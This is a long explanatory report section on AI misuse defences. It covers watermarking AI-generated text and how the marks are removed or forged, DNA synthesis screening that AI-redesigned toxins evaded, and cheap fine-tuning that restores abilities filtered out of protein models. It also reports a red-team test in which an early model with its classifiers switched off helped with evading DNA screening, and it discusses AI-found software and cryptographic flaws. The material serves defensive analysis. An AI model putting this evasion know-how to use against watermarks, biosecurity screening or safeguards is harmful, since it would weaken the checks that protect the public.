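A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, describes one way to comply. The law firm DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) explains its main requirements. Providers should use both signed metadata and a watermark for most content, since no single technique is good enough. A single mark is enough for plain text because it can't carry metadata. Providers must also offer a way to check for their marks, normally free of charge, though they may restrict text detectors to verified experts because text watermarks are less reliable.

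The European Commission and the EU's AI Board have judged the code adequate, so companies can show that they comply with the law by signing the code and following it. As of 18 November 2026, the Commission listed 266 signatories, 103 of them for the part on marking. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed that part, but xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Midjourney were not on the list. Companies that haven't signed must still comply with the law if they offer their systems in the EU, and they have to convince national authorities that their own methods are adequate.

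The signatories also differ in where they watermark text. Anthropic watermarks text from Claude worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the marks to one region. OpenAI announced its text watermark, textGrain, in October for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU only. Customers who use OpenAI's models through the API can opt in anywhere, according to *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), though a propagandist presumably would not.

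The public can't yet check a suspicious article for Claude's watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes the text detector as a private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. Some restriction helps security, because unlimited access would let someone trying to evade detection keep editing a text until the detector no longer flagged it.

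### How well the marks hold up

*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's detector, with a target false positive rate of 1%, catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages. After someone changes a quarter of the words, it catches 17%.

Suppose a newspaper checks 1,000 reader comments of that length, of which ChatGPT wrote 100. The detector would correctly flag about 80 of those and wrongly flag about 9 of the other 900. If the people who posted the AI-written comments had changed a quarter of the words, the detector would correctly flag only 17 of the 100 and still wrongly flag about 9 others, so about a third of its flags would be wrong.

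These results are much worse than the 98.4% that Kirchenbauer and colleagues reported, even though they allowed far fewer false positives. This is probably partly because today's chat models put more probability on a single next word than the small model in the 2023 test did, so a watermark can change fewer of their word choices.

Short messages are even harder to mark. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, says the drafters discussed a threshold for very short text with major providers and set it at 200 tokens, or about 150 words (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Many scam messages and social media posts are shorter than that.

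Better engineering may improve these figures, but there is a theoretical limit. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) defines a strong watermark as one that an attacker with limited computing power can't erase without making the content significantly worse. The paper proves that strong watermarks are impossible if, roughly, the attacker can judge the quality of an answer and can make changes that often preserve that quality.

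Intuitively, a detector with few false positives has to treat most good answers to a question as unmarked, so someone who can move freely from one good answer to another will eventually reach an unmarked one. Zhang and colleagues also tested their attack on existing text and image watermarks, including the green list, and removed them all with only minor loss of quality. They expect their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve.

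The proof doesn't rule out watermarks that survive casual editing or take some effort to remove. These may be enough to identify a student who pastes in an essay or a spammer who doesn't rewrite the output. They are much less useful against a government running a propaganda campaign, because the government has the motive and the means to remove them.

### Unmarked models and misleading marks

A determined misuser may be able to generate content without a watermark. The program that inserts a text watermark normally runs alongside the model, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave that program out. A developer could try to train the watermark into the weights, but it would then have to resist tampering, as refusals and unlearning must. The absence of a mark is therefore very weak evidence that a person made something, and it will be weaker still if capable unmarked models remain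 easy to get.

A mark can also mislead people when it is present. If Claude translates a human-written article, the translation carries the watermark because Claude chose every word. Anthropic therefore says that a detected mark shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point. Someone could exploit this confusion to discredit a genuine document by circulating a marked version of it.

Forgery is another risk. Anyone who obtained the key to a developer's text watermark could produce text that appeared to come from that developer's model. C2PA signatures are harder to forge as long as the signing keys stay secret, but a valid signature proves only which device or program signed a file, not that the scene in a photograph was real. Forged marks could do more damage than missing ones if courts or newspapers came to treat marks as proof.

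### Who can make provenance work

Only the organisation that runs a language model can insert this kind of text watermark, because the key has to influence each token as the model picks it. Designing a good one takes machine learning skill, but companies can build on each other's work. Google published its text method and Anthropic adapted it, while OpenAI adopted Google's watermark for images. One more safety researcher working on watermarks would probably add little, unless they found a way to mark short texts or make marks much harder to remove.

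Overcoming many of the remaining obstacles requires agreement between organisations. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, points out that a fact-checker currently has to try each developer's detector in turn. Companies that signed the code have promised a shared solution by 2 February 2027, such as a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use.

Social media platforms then have to preserve the marks and show them to users, but they may have little commercial reason to do so. In comments summarised by Uuk, Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it. Regulators can push platforms to show the marks, though DLA Piper warns that in a long chain of suppliers, each company may assume another is handling the marking.

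If camera makers built cryptographic signing into most new cameras, a newspaper could ask for a signed original before publishing a picture, instead of trying to recognise every fake. This would take cooperation between companies, but no machine learning.

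## What does machine learning add to defence against biological attack?

Someone who has a model's answers on how to make a biological weapon still needs materials. One of these, synthetic DNA, comes mostly from companies that can check what they are selling and to whom. These checks give defenders another chance to stop someone who has got past a model's safeguards or used an open-weight model without any.

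### Checking a DNA order

A scientist who wants to study a protein can order DNA that encodes it from a synthesis company, which ships it within days. DNA is a chain of units called nucleotides, and each group of three specifies one amino acid in the protein. Before the company ships the order, its software compares both the DNA and the protein it would produce with databases of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the match is close enough, a person reviews the order.

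The company also checks the customer. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* lists things to verify, including who the customer is, whether their institution is legitimate and whether their stated research is plausible. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, so a match doesn't automatically end the sale.

The software looks for similar sequences. If two chains of 100 amino acids match at 90 positions, they are 90% identical, and the software will easily detect the resemblance. But a protein's effect depends largely on the shape it folds into, and chains with much lower identity can fold into nearly the same shape. AI design tools can now propose such chains on request. The software has difficulty recognising them, much as a plagiarism checker has difficulty recognising a good paraphrase, which is why Microsoft called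 its investigation of the problem the Paraphrase Project.

### The Paraphrase Project

In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to worry that freely available design tools could hide known toxins from the screening software that DNA suppliers use. He and Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist and protein engineering expert, used such tools to generate thousands of variants of the toxin ricin, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. They then tested whether the software would flag the variants. The team did all of this on computers and did not make the proteins to see whether they worked.

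*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reported that the screening software could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences. Jacob Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes one of the screening tools, told MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025), that his tool caught almost none of 10,000 versions of one toxin.

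The software's developers then updated their databases and detection algorithms. In a second trial, the tools caught 97% of the sequences judged most dangerous, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec.

A 3% miss rate would let through 300 of 10,000 variants, but a buyer would not know in advance which ones would pass or which would work. If a buyer had to order three designs to get one that worked, and the misses were independent, all three would pass about once in 37,000 attempts. The real chance is probably higher, because similar designs are likely to get past the same tool, but each extra order still adds to the buyer's risk of being caught.

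The 97% figure also depends on a prediction about which variants matter. The researchers used software to estimate how closely each variant would fold like the original, but a protein can keep its shape and lose its effect. A later laboratory study, using harmless proteins as stand-ins, suggested that the design tools it tested may not be good enough to produce proteins that both work and evade the patched screening software.

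The project needed partners with many kinds of skill. Microsoft contributed machine learning and protein design, and its security staff advised on how to handle a newly discovered vulnerability. Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies sell synthetic DNA, so they know what real orders look like. RTX BBN Technologies, Battelle and Aclid work on screening software. The other two partners were the University of Birmingham and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science in Geneva, which now decides who may see the sensitive data from a follow-up study.

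Machine learning was therefore essential, but it was only part of the work. The design tools were open source, so the team did not need access to the internals of a leading language model.

### How far the patches go

*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four patched tools could recognise the redesigned proteins from short pieces of their DNA. A 2024 US government framework asked for screening of pieces as short as 200 nucleotides, enough to encode 66 amino acids, and recommended reducing this to 50 nucleotides by October 2026. Two of the tools worked well at 50 nucleotides without further changes. The developers of the other two supplied newer versions, which did better.

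The researchers scored each tool with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes account of both missed threats and false alarms:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

Here *TP* is the number of dangerous sequences the tool flags and *FN* the number it misses. *TN* is the number of harmless sequences it passes and *FP* the number it wrongly flags. A perfect tool scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0. A tool that correctly classifies 90 of 100 dangerous sequences and 90 of 100 harmless ones scores (8,100 − 100) / 10,000 = 0.8. If it gets only 75 of each right, it scores 0.5.

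At 50 nucleotides, the four tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8, so a supplier's choice of software makes a large difference. The test was also easier than it sounds, because the researchers used only variants that at least three of the four tools had flagged at full length in the earlier study. It shows that cutting these sequences into pieces did not prevent the better tools from detecting them, but it doesn't measure how well the tools would detect the variants they had missed before.

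All the screening tools did worse as the pieces became less like natural sequences. Wittmann and colleagues warn that existing screening software would be ineffective if a future design tool could make working proteins that hardly resemble natural ones. They think today's design tools mostly can't do this.

### Predicting what a sequence does

The long-term remedy is to predict whether a sequence would do something dangerous, whatever it looks like. For a long sequence, software can predict the folded shape and compare it with the shapes of known toxins. A short piece doesn't contain enough of the protein for this to work, so a model would have to infer the function directly from the piece. Wittmann and colleagues are unsure whether that is possible for heavily altered sequences. The software might also need information about the rest of the order, the customer's other orders and the customer's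 identity. Developers have begun work on such systems, but none is ready for use.

Some early results are encouraging. In *Beyond Sequence Similarity*, Amanfu tested biological sequence models on 4,060 toxin and harmless sequences, keeping close relatives of the test sequences out of the training data. A DNA model and a protein model together caught 85.8% of the toxins at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 72% for the DNA model alone.

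Even a 1% false positive rate could take up a lot of staff time. If a supplier received 100,000 harmless orders, the system would wrongly flag 1,000 of them, and reviewing those at 15 minutes each would take 250 hours. Function prediction will therefore have to become more precise before suppliers can use it on every order. Until then, they could limit it to orders that already look suspicious for another reason.

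### Safeguards on biological design models

Developers could also limit what the design tools can do. These tools are mostly specialised models that learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. The three main kinds of safeguard are leaving dangerous viruses' sequences out of the training data, giving access only to approved users, and screening the model's outputs.

Few developers do any of this. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* lists 1,196 models released since September 2024, of which only 3.2% have any documented safeguard. More than half of the models with safeguards are leading general-purpose language models. Excluding such language models, the share with safeguards is 1.4%, or roughly 17 models. About a third of the 17 filter their training data, but only one or so filters outputs at run time.

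The figure of 1.4% probably makes the problem look worse than it is, since many of these models may be too harmless to need safeguards. But *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, described access controls as widely used for biological tools, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. One likely reason safeguards are scarce is that universities produce most of the models. A small academic group is unlikely to have anyone assigned to build safeguards, and it may want to publish its model so that others can check and extend the work.

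Output screening is difficult because a biological design model's answer may be only a string of amino acids, whereas a language model's answer about weapons contains words that a classifier can learn to recognise. Deciding whether the string is dangerous requires predicting its function, which is the same problem that DNA suppliers face. It may make more sense to solve it at the supplier, whose software can check an order whichever model designed it. Users also can't remove the supplier's filter, as they can an output filter on an open-weight model.

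Managed access is easier if the model stays on its developer's servers. *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) describes OpenAI's trust-based access programme for its biology model GPT-Rosalind-6. Developers who also want to publish weights could confine the dangerous knowledge to a small set of weights during training, then remove that set from the public version. One training run would then produce a full model for approved users and a limited one for everyone else.

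### Does the missing ability come back?

Data filtering is the main safeguard on two prominent models, Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tests how well it works by comparing protein models trained with and without viral proteins, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford University, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and elsewhere.

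In one test, the models ranked mutations by how they would affect a protein, and the researchers compared these rankings with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 means the rankings agree perfectly with the measurements, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table shows how much higher the correlation was for the largest model than for the smallest.

| Training data | Improvement on viral proteins | Improvement on other proteins |
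|---|---|---|
| All proteins | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| No viral proteins | 0.071 | 0.231 |

Filtering therefore removed almost two-thirds of the improvement on viral proteins and hardly affected the rest. But most of the effect came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For the largest model, this was the only family where the researchers could be confident that filtering had reduced performance on this test.

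They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences. Even the largest model matched its unfiltered counterpart after 12 to 20 hours on one specialised chip, which cost $47 to $79. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, this fine-tuning took about 0.25% to 0.4% as much computation as pretraining. The cost rose with model size, as did the cost of undoing some defences in language models, but it would have to be far higher to stop anyone with a modest budget.

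The attack still requires the right data and someone who knows how to fine-tune a model. But protein sequences are easier to find than hazardous documents, because scientists share them in large public databases. Filtering therefore looks weaker for protein models than for language models, even where the computing required is similar. It may be more useful to control access to new experimental data that link a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report experts' warnings that training models on such data could make dangerous pathogens easier to create.

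### When a general model can design proteins

Until recently, the difficulty of using biological tools gave some protection, because a user had to choose the right tool, prepare its inputs, write scripts and interpret the results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) points out that a general AI agent can help with all of these steps without advancing biology. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-2026 and found it very good at reproducing published biological AI tools and designing proteins (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). An agent that can rebuild a published tool could presumably also help someone fine-tune one, so the skill needed to undo a filter may not be an obstacle for long.

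General-purpose models are also beginning to design proteins themselves. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that GPT-6 models could design protein structures and sequences using reasoning and code. OpenAI and the protein company Onava tested the designs in a laboratory. The results below come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026).

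| What the model designed | Designs tested | Designs that bound their target |
|---|---|---|
| Small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 (10.9%) |
| New versions of the binding loops in six nanobodies (very small antibodies) | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| New versions of fragments of five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 (66%) |

The first result is the most relevant here, because the model designed a new protein instead of modifying one that already worked. The 10.9% success rate is lower than the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, although the figures come from separate experiments. GPT-6.2 designed the structures, but specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test.

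A newer internal model may need less help. In a computer test of designing proteins around a required feature, 43.7% of the model's designs met the criteria, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. Nobody has yet confirmed the internal model's result in a laboratory.

Binding to a target is an ordinary step in drug design and doesn't make a protein dangerous. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* notes that proteins that bind to a virus's surface could become treatments, and that others could capture a pathogen so that a test can detect it. But the result shows why controls on specialised models may not be enough. If a general model can apply physics, chemistry and biology to design proteins, leaving viruses out of Evo 2's training data won't stop someone from using the general model instead.

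Developers can still protect a hosted general model with refusals and classifiers, although these need testing too. SecureBio had early access to GPT-6.2 Astra and asked it for help with evading DNA screening (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). Versions with all their safeguards on always refused, but an early version with the separate classifiers switched off rarely did. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test.

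Once open-weight models without these protections reach similar ability, the DNA supplier may be the last place where anyone checks the design.

### Which part limits defence most?

At present, gaps in screening coverage are probably a bigger problem than the quality of the software. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Wheeler, Carter and colleagues, 2024) reported that no country legally required suppliers to screen orders. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, did so voluntarily, and they made up most but not all of the world market. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* reports that the UK, the US, New Zealand and the EU have since put forward guidance or legislation.

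Suppose, for illustration, that suppliers with screening receive 80% of dangerous orders and that their software catches 97% of those. Screening then stops 77.6% of all dangerous orders. Better software that catches 99% would raise this only to 79.2%, while extending the existing software to every supplier would raise it to 97%. The difference is even greater if buyers look for suppliers that don't screen. Getting every supplier to screen takes laws, inspections and affordable software, but hardly any new machine learning.

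The attacker's skill matters too. Bettelheim and Owens describe a survey of more than 100 national security experts, in which respondents thought AI's main danger was that it would make biological weapons accessible to less skilled people and states. A novice is more likely to order a known dangerous sequence, which ordinary similarity screening can catch, than a disguised one. Better function prediction would mostly help against skilled attackers, at least until AI agents can give novices the same skills.

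Some of the most dependable defences don't require anyone to recognise the pathogen. Well-fitted respirators and good ventilation protect against airborne viruses whether they evolved naturally or came from a design model. Governments can buy protective equipment and improve buildings without AI expertise. Vaccine stocks protect only against diseases that someone has anticipated. AI may speed up the design of new vaccines, but companies still have to test and manufacture them.

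With funding for regular samples, laboratories can sequence the genetic material in wastewater to look for signs of an outbreak before many people seek treatment. Simple matching against known sequences is enough to find a known virus, but recognising an unfamiliar engineered one may require the same kind of function prediction as DNA screening.

DNA screening also has very few people working on it. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, from the US think tank IFP, counts fewer than 50 full-time worldwide. One more person could therefore make a substantial difference, but that person might as easily be a lawyer or a software engineer as a machine learning researcher.

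Function prediction is the strongest reason to add machine learning researchers now. About two years passed between when Horvitz first worried about the problem and when a study of patched software was published, even though the method already existed. Function prediction may take longer, and suppliers will need it before design tools can make working proteins that look nothing like natural ones. Researchers who already train models on proteins and DNA are best prepared for this work. A researcher who has spent years studying misaligned language models would have to learn a good deal of biology first.

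## What does machine learning add to defence against cyberattack?

Cyber defence is closer than biology to what language-model researchers already know, because a model that can write software can also look for mistakes in it. Some of these mistakes are vulnerabilities, which let an outsider make a program do something its owner doesn't want. For example, a hospital's booking website might show any patient's record to anyone who asks because a programmer left out a check.

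### From finding a flaw to fixing it

Finding a flaw protects nobody by itself. Defenders have to complete five steps:

1. Find code that looks unsafe.
2. Confirm that the flaw is real, usually by making the program misbehave in a test.
3. Write a repair, called a patch.
4. Test that the patch closes the flaw without breaking anything else.
5. Install the patched version on every machine that uses the program.

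AI can now speed up the first four steps, though people still check much of the work. It has done much less for the fifth. If thousands of hospitals use the booking software, each has to schedule the update, perhaps take the system offline, and replace any equipment too old to run the new version.

### The DARPA challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested how far software could get through the first four steps without human help. In its two-year AI Cyber Challenge, teams competed to build systems that secure open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. According to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, the rules prohibited human interaction and gave points for finding flaws, proving that they existed and patching them correctly.

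For the AIxCC final in August 2025, DARPA planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code and gave each of the seven finalists four hours of cloud computing, according to Cybersecurity Dive. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that together the teams found 54 of the flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). A patch took 45 minutes on average. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

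DARPA elsewhere gives higher rates for the final, with 86% found and 68% patched. These rates appear to be based on a total of 63, the number of challenges given in *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, by the US health research agency ARPA-H. The lower rates better show what share of the planted flaws the teams found and patched.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. They produced patches for 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws. The sample is small, but the lack of C patches is a reason for caution because much of the world's most basic software is written in C.

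DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per successful task, but a team could succeed at a task just by proving that a flaw existed. The seven teams together spent $359,000 on computing and language models, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that they patched. That figure is too high for a single system, because the teams often repeated one another's work. The true cost of a patch is probably between $152 and $8,300.

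The winning team combined engineers from Samsung and three universities, and the second- and third-placed teams were security firms. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave technical support and $350,000 in model credits, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025). Security experts outside the AI companies could therefore build good repair systems, as long as they had access to capable models. In a paid follow-up that ended in March 2026, the finalists found 83 more flaws in important software, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

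### More flaws than people can fix

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within about a month the company and roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The company wrote that the bottleneck had shifted from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them.

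Anthropic also used the model to search open-source software for flaws. In the table, the number of potential flaws comes from *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026), and the other figures come from the company's public dashboard, as quoted in a post on Openwall (2026).

| Open-source flaws, late May 2026 | Number | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
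| Flagged by the model | 23,019 | – |
| Reported to the projects | 1,596 | 6.9% |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 6.1% |

The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of these results in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He found it odd that almost none of the flaws had patches and objected that Anthropic withheld the details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but outsiders then can't check how many of the 23,019 are real. The low share of patches is less surprising, because many projects had known about their flaws for only a few weeks.

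Software maintainers provide stronger evidence of a bottleneck. Anthropic said several had asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches. They were also receiving many poor AI-written bug reports from other people, and someone had to read each one to find out it was worthless.

If a project's volunteers could patch 10 flaws a month and AI tools raised valid reports from 10 to 100 a month, 1,080 flaws would be waiting after a year. A tool that found flaws twice as fast would only lengthen the queue, while one that let the volunteers patch twice as fast would result in 120 more fixes a year. Better discovery could still help if it showed the volunteers which flaws to fix first.

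### When a head start helps defenders

A defender can only confirm a flaw by making the program fail, which is also how an attack begins. This makes it hard to train a model to do only one of these, as Moonshot found when it cut security material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. An attacker also needs only one usable flaw and can stop after the second step, whereas a defender has to complete all five steps for as many flaws as possible.

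Defenders have some advantages. They can search a program before releasing it, and the owner of private software can give a model code that attackers have never seen. Developers can also give defenders an advantage by letting them use a new model first. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that Anthropic later extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI judged in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability, and it limited the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers at first.

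The value of a head start depends mainly on how fast defenders can use it. Suppose they get a model 90 days before attackers have one as good. They find a flaw at once and release a patch on day 30, and organisations install it at a steady rate until the last computer has it on day 150. On day 90, half of the computers will still be exposed. Doubling the head start to 180 days would protect all of them, but so would halving the installation time, since installation would then finish on day 90.

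Installing patches faster also helps because a published patch can show attackers where the flaw was. Some of them then won't need to wait for a better model, so a longer head start won't protect computers that remain unpatched after the patch is published.

The number of flaws also matters. If a program has 20 flaws that an attacker could find and defenders fix 15, an attacker who searches at random will take about four times as long to find one of the remaining five. That delay may make a criminal choose another target, but a patient government would probably keep looking. Defenders also lose their head start if attackers get the model. The contractors who obtained a key to Mythos Preview showed that this can happen even when a developer tries to restrict access.

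In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) names hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. The signatories called the time remaining a "defenders' window", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Several signatories have a commercial interest in the warning because they sell AI or security services, but its reasoning is sound if attackers will soon have similar models.

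### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent a message, is the clearest case of AI developers learning about a danger before almost anyone else. RSA, an old but still common method, relies on the difficulty of factoring. Multiplying the primes 61 and 53 to get 3,233 is easy, but recovering them from 3,233 is harder. A 1024-bit RSA key contains a product of two primes that is about 309 digits long, and anyone who can factor it can read the messages the key protects or forge its owner's signature.

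In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA. One makes signatures easier to forge and the other makes keys easier to factor (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure, so defenders only had to find the short keys still in use and replace them with longer ones.

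In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, the two companies disclosed more serious findings. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat. They told the US government about them but did not publish their methods.

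These weaknesses are in the mathematics, so programmers can't patch them and organisations have to replace the method. The government wants them to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI said that the official post-quantum standards don't share the weaknesses.

Most defenders have to make this change without knowing exactly what is wrong. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed but couldn't give all the details. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his advice to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common method.

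The replacements may not be permanent either. A few days earlier, Anthropic had published separate research that slightly weakened the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) reports that the company saw no practical way to break the standards but had become "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. Organisations therefore need systems whose cryptography is easy to change again.

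Replacing cryptography is slow even for the companies that found the problem. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they first planned. Google's target is 2029, and the US government's deadline for federal systems is 2030. Some of the harm may already be irreversible. The National Security Agency (NSA), the main American code-breaking agency, warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. New cryptography can't protect data that they have already copied.

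An earlier case shows that a weakness is much easier to deal with when researchers find it before the system is in use. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a signature method that was then a candidate for an official standard and had been examined by experts for two years. Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026) reports that, for the smallest test version, the attack reduced the work of recovering a secret key from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, or about 67 million times fewer. HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the method. No production systems were affected, so nobody had to install a fix.

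Mythos Preview did that research, along with work on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, in 60 hours at an estimated cost of $100,000. Willison (2026) reports that the main human contribution was telling it not to give up and to find something worth publishing. Confirming such results can take more expertise. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the keys. Subtler results like the one on AES are harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, but an expert often has to check that it proves the right statement.

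### Should the research slow down?

The NSA responded to the companies' progress by asking them to pause AI-powered cryptography research. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all done so, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources. The agency is also considering rules that would require people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive work of this kind and give the agency the first look at significant findings. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, is less sure that every company complied.

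VandeHei reports that the companies have not broken encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials fear that China might steal the work and finish it. The risk of theft is the best argument for pausing the work before there is a finished result to steal.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues against slowing the research. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. She accepts that researchers should be careful about when they disclose a weakness in a system people rely on, but she distinguishes this from delaying its discovery. People trust a cryptographic method because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, and a pause in one country won't stop adversaries elsewhere from trying. Goldwasser co-founded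 a company that sells encryption products, so she has a stake in the field, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

The security expert Christopher Soghoian objects on similar grounds in the Reuters report: "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of the unnamed sources said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates China's models were only 90 days behind. On those figures, the company has given up about two-thirds of its lead in this area.

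Goldwasser's argument seems strongest for methods like HAWK that are not yet in use, because finding a weakness early avoids having to replace them later. Green, quoted by Willison, likewise thinks this is an excellent time for AI to become good at breaking codes in public, while the world is choosing new ones. The case for delay is stronger when a finding would let someone attack a system that will take years to replace. Even then, two months is only about 6% of a three-year replacement programme, so a pause of that length gains little time unless organisations also move faster.

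VandeHei describes the NSA as the only US federal agency able to test leading models and deal with an unexpected encryption crisis, so in cryptography at least one existing institution has rare technical skill that could help it handle misuse. But the AI companies still told the NSA about these advances, and an agency whose work includes breaking codes may sometimes prefer to keep a weakness secret. The joint statement suggests that the companies are also needed to build safeguards, since they are adding some to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

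### What attackers are using now

Few attackers need new techniques. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI (as distinct from attacks that AI agents carry out without instruction), according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open-weight models or illicitly resold access to hosted ones. The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

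Attacks that take less effort can do a lot of damage even if they are unsophisticated. Suppose that 2% of organisations have left a well-known flaw unpatched. A criminal with time to try 10 organisations has an 18% chance of finding at least one that is unpatched. With AI tools that can try 200, the chance rises to 98%. Organisations therefore have less time to install the same patch.

The centre can report only the attacks it knows about, and it is more likely to miss a truly new method. Its findings also cover only a few months, when the strongest models were mostly under their developers' control. They are still good evidence that installation, along with other routine security, currently limits defence more than discovery does. The centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, gave similar advice after the cryptography warning in December. He urged organisations with sensitive data or critical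 systems to move to new methods faster, but said most users should keep improving their general security and take a measured approach to the change.

Discovering weaknesses remains valuable when it changes what people install. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own migration to post-quantum cryptography by years after learning of the weaknesses, even though the standards already existed. But most of the work after such a discovery falls to system administrators, equipment suppliers and the people who set their budgets. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor told Otto that the migration would be hardest for critical infrastructure and other organisations short of money and staff.

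Machine learning researchers could probably contribute most by making the second, third and fourth steps more reliable. Maintainers need fewer false reports, and they need patches they can accept without redoing the work. The DARPA finalists patched none of the real flaws in C, which suggests that there was plenty of room for improvement in 2025. Someone who already trains language models to write code could start on this without learning a new field, but they would need security engineers to judge the patches.

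## Who else could build these safeguards, and would companies build them anyway?

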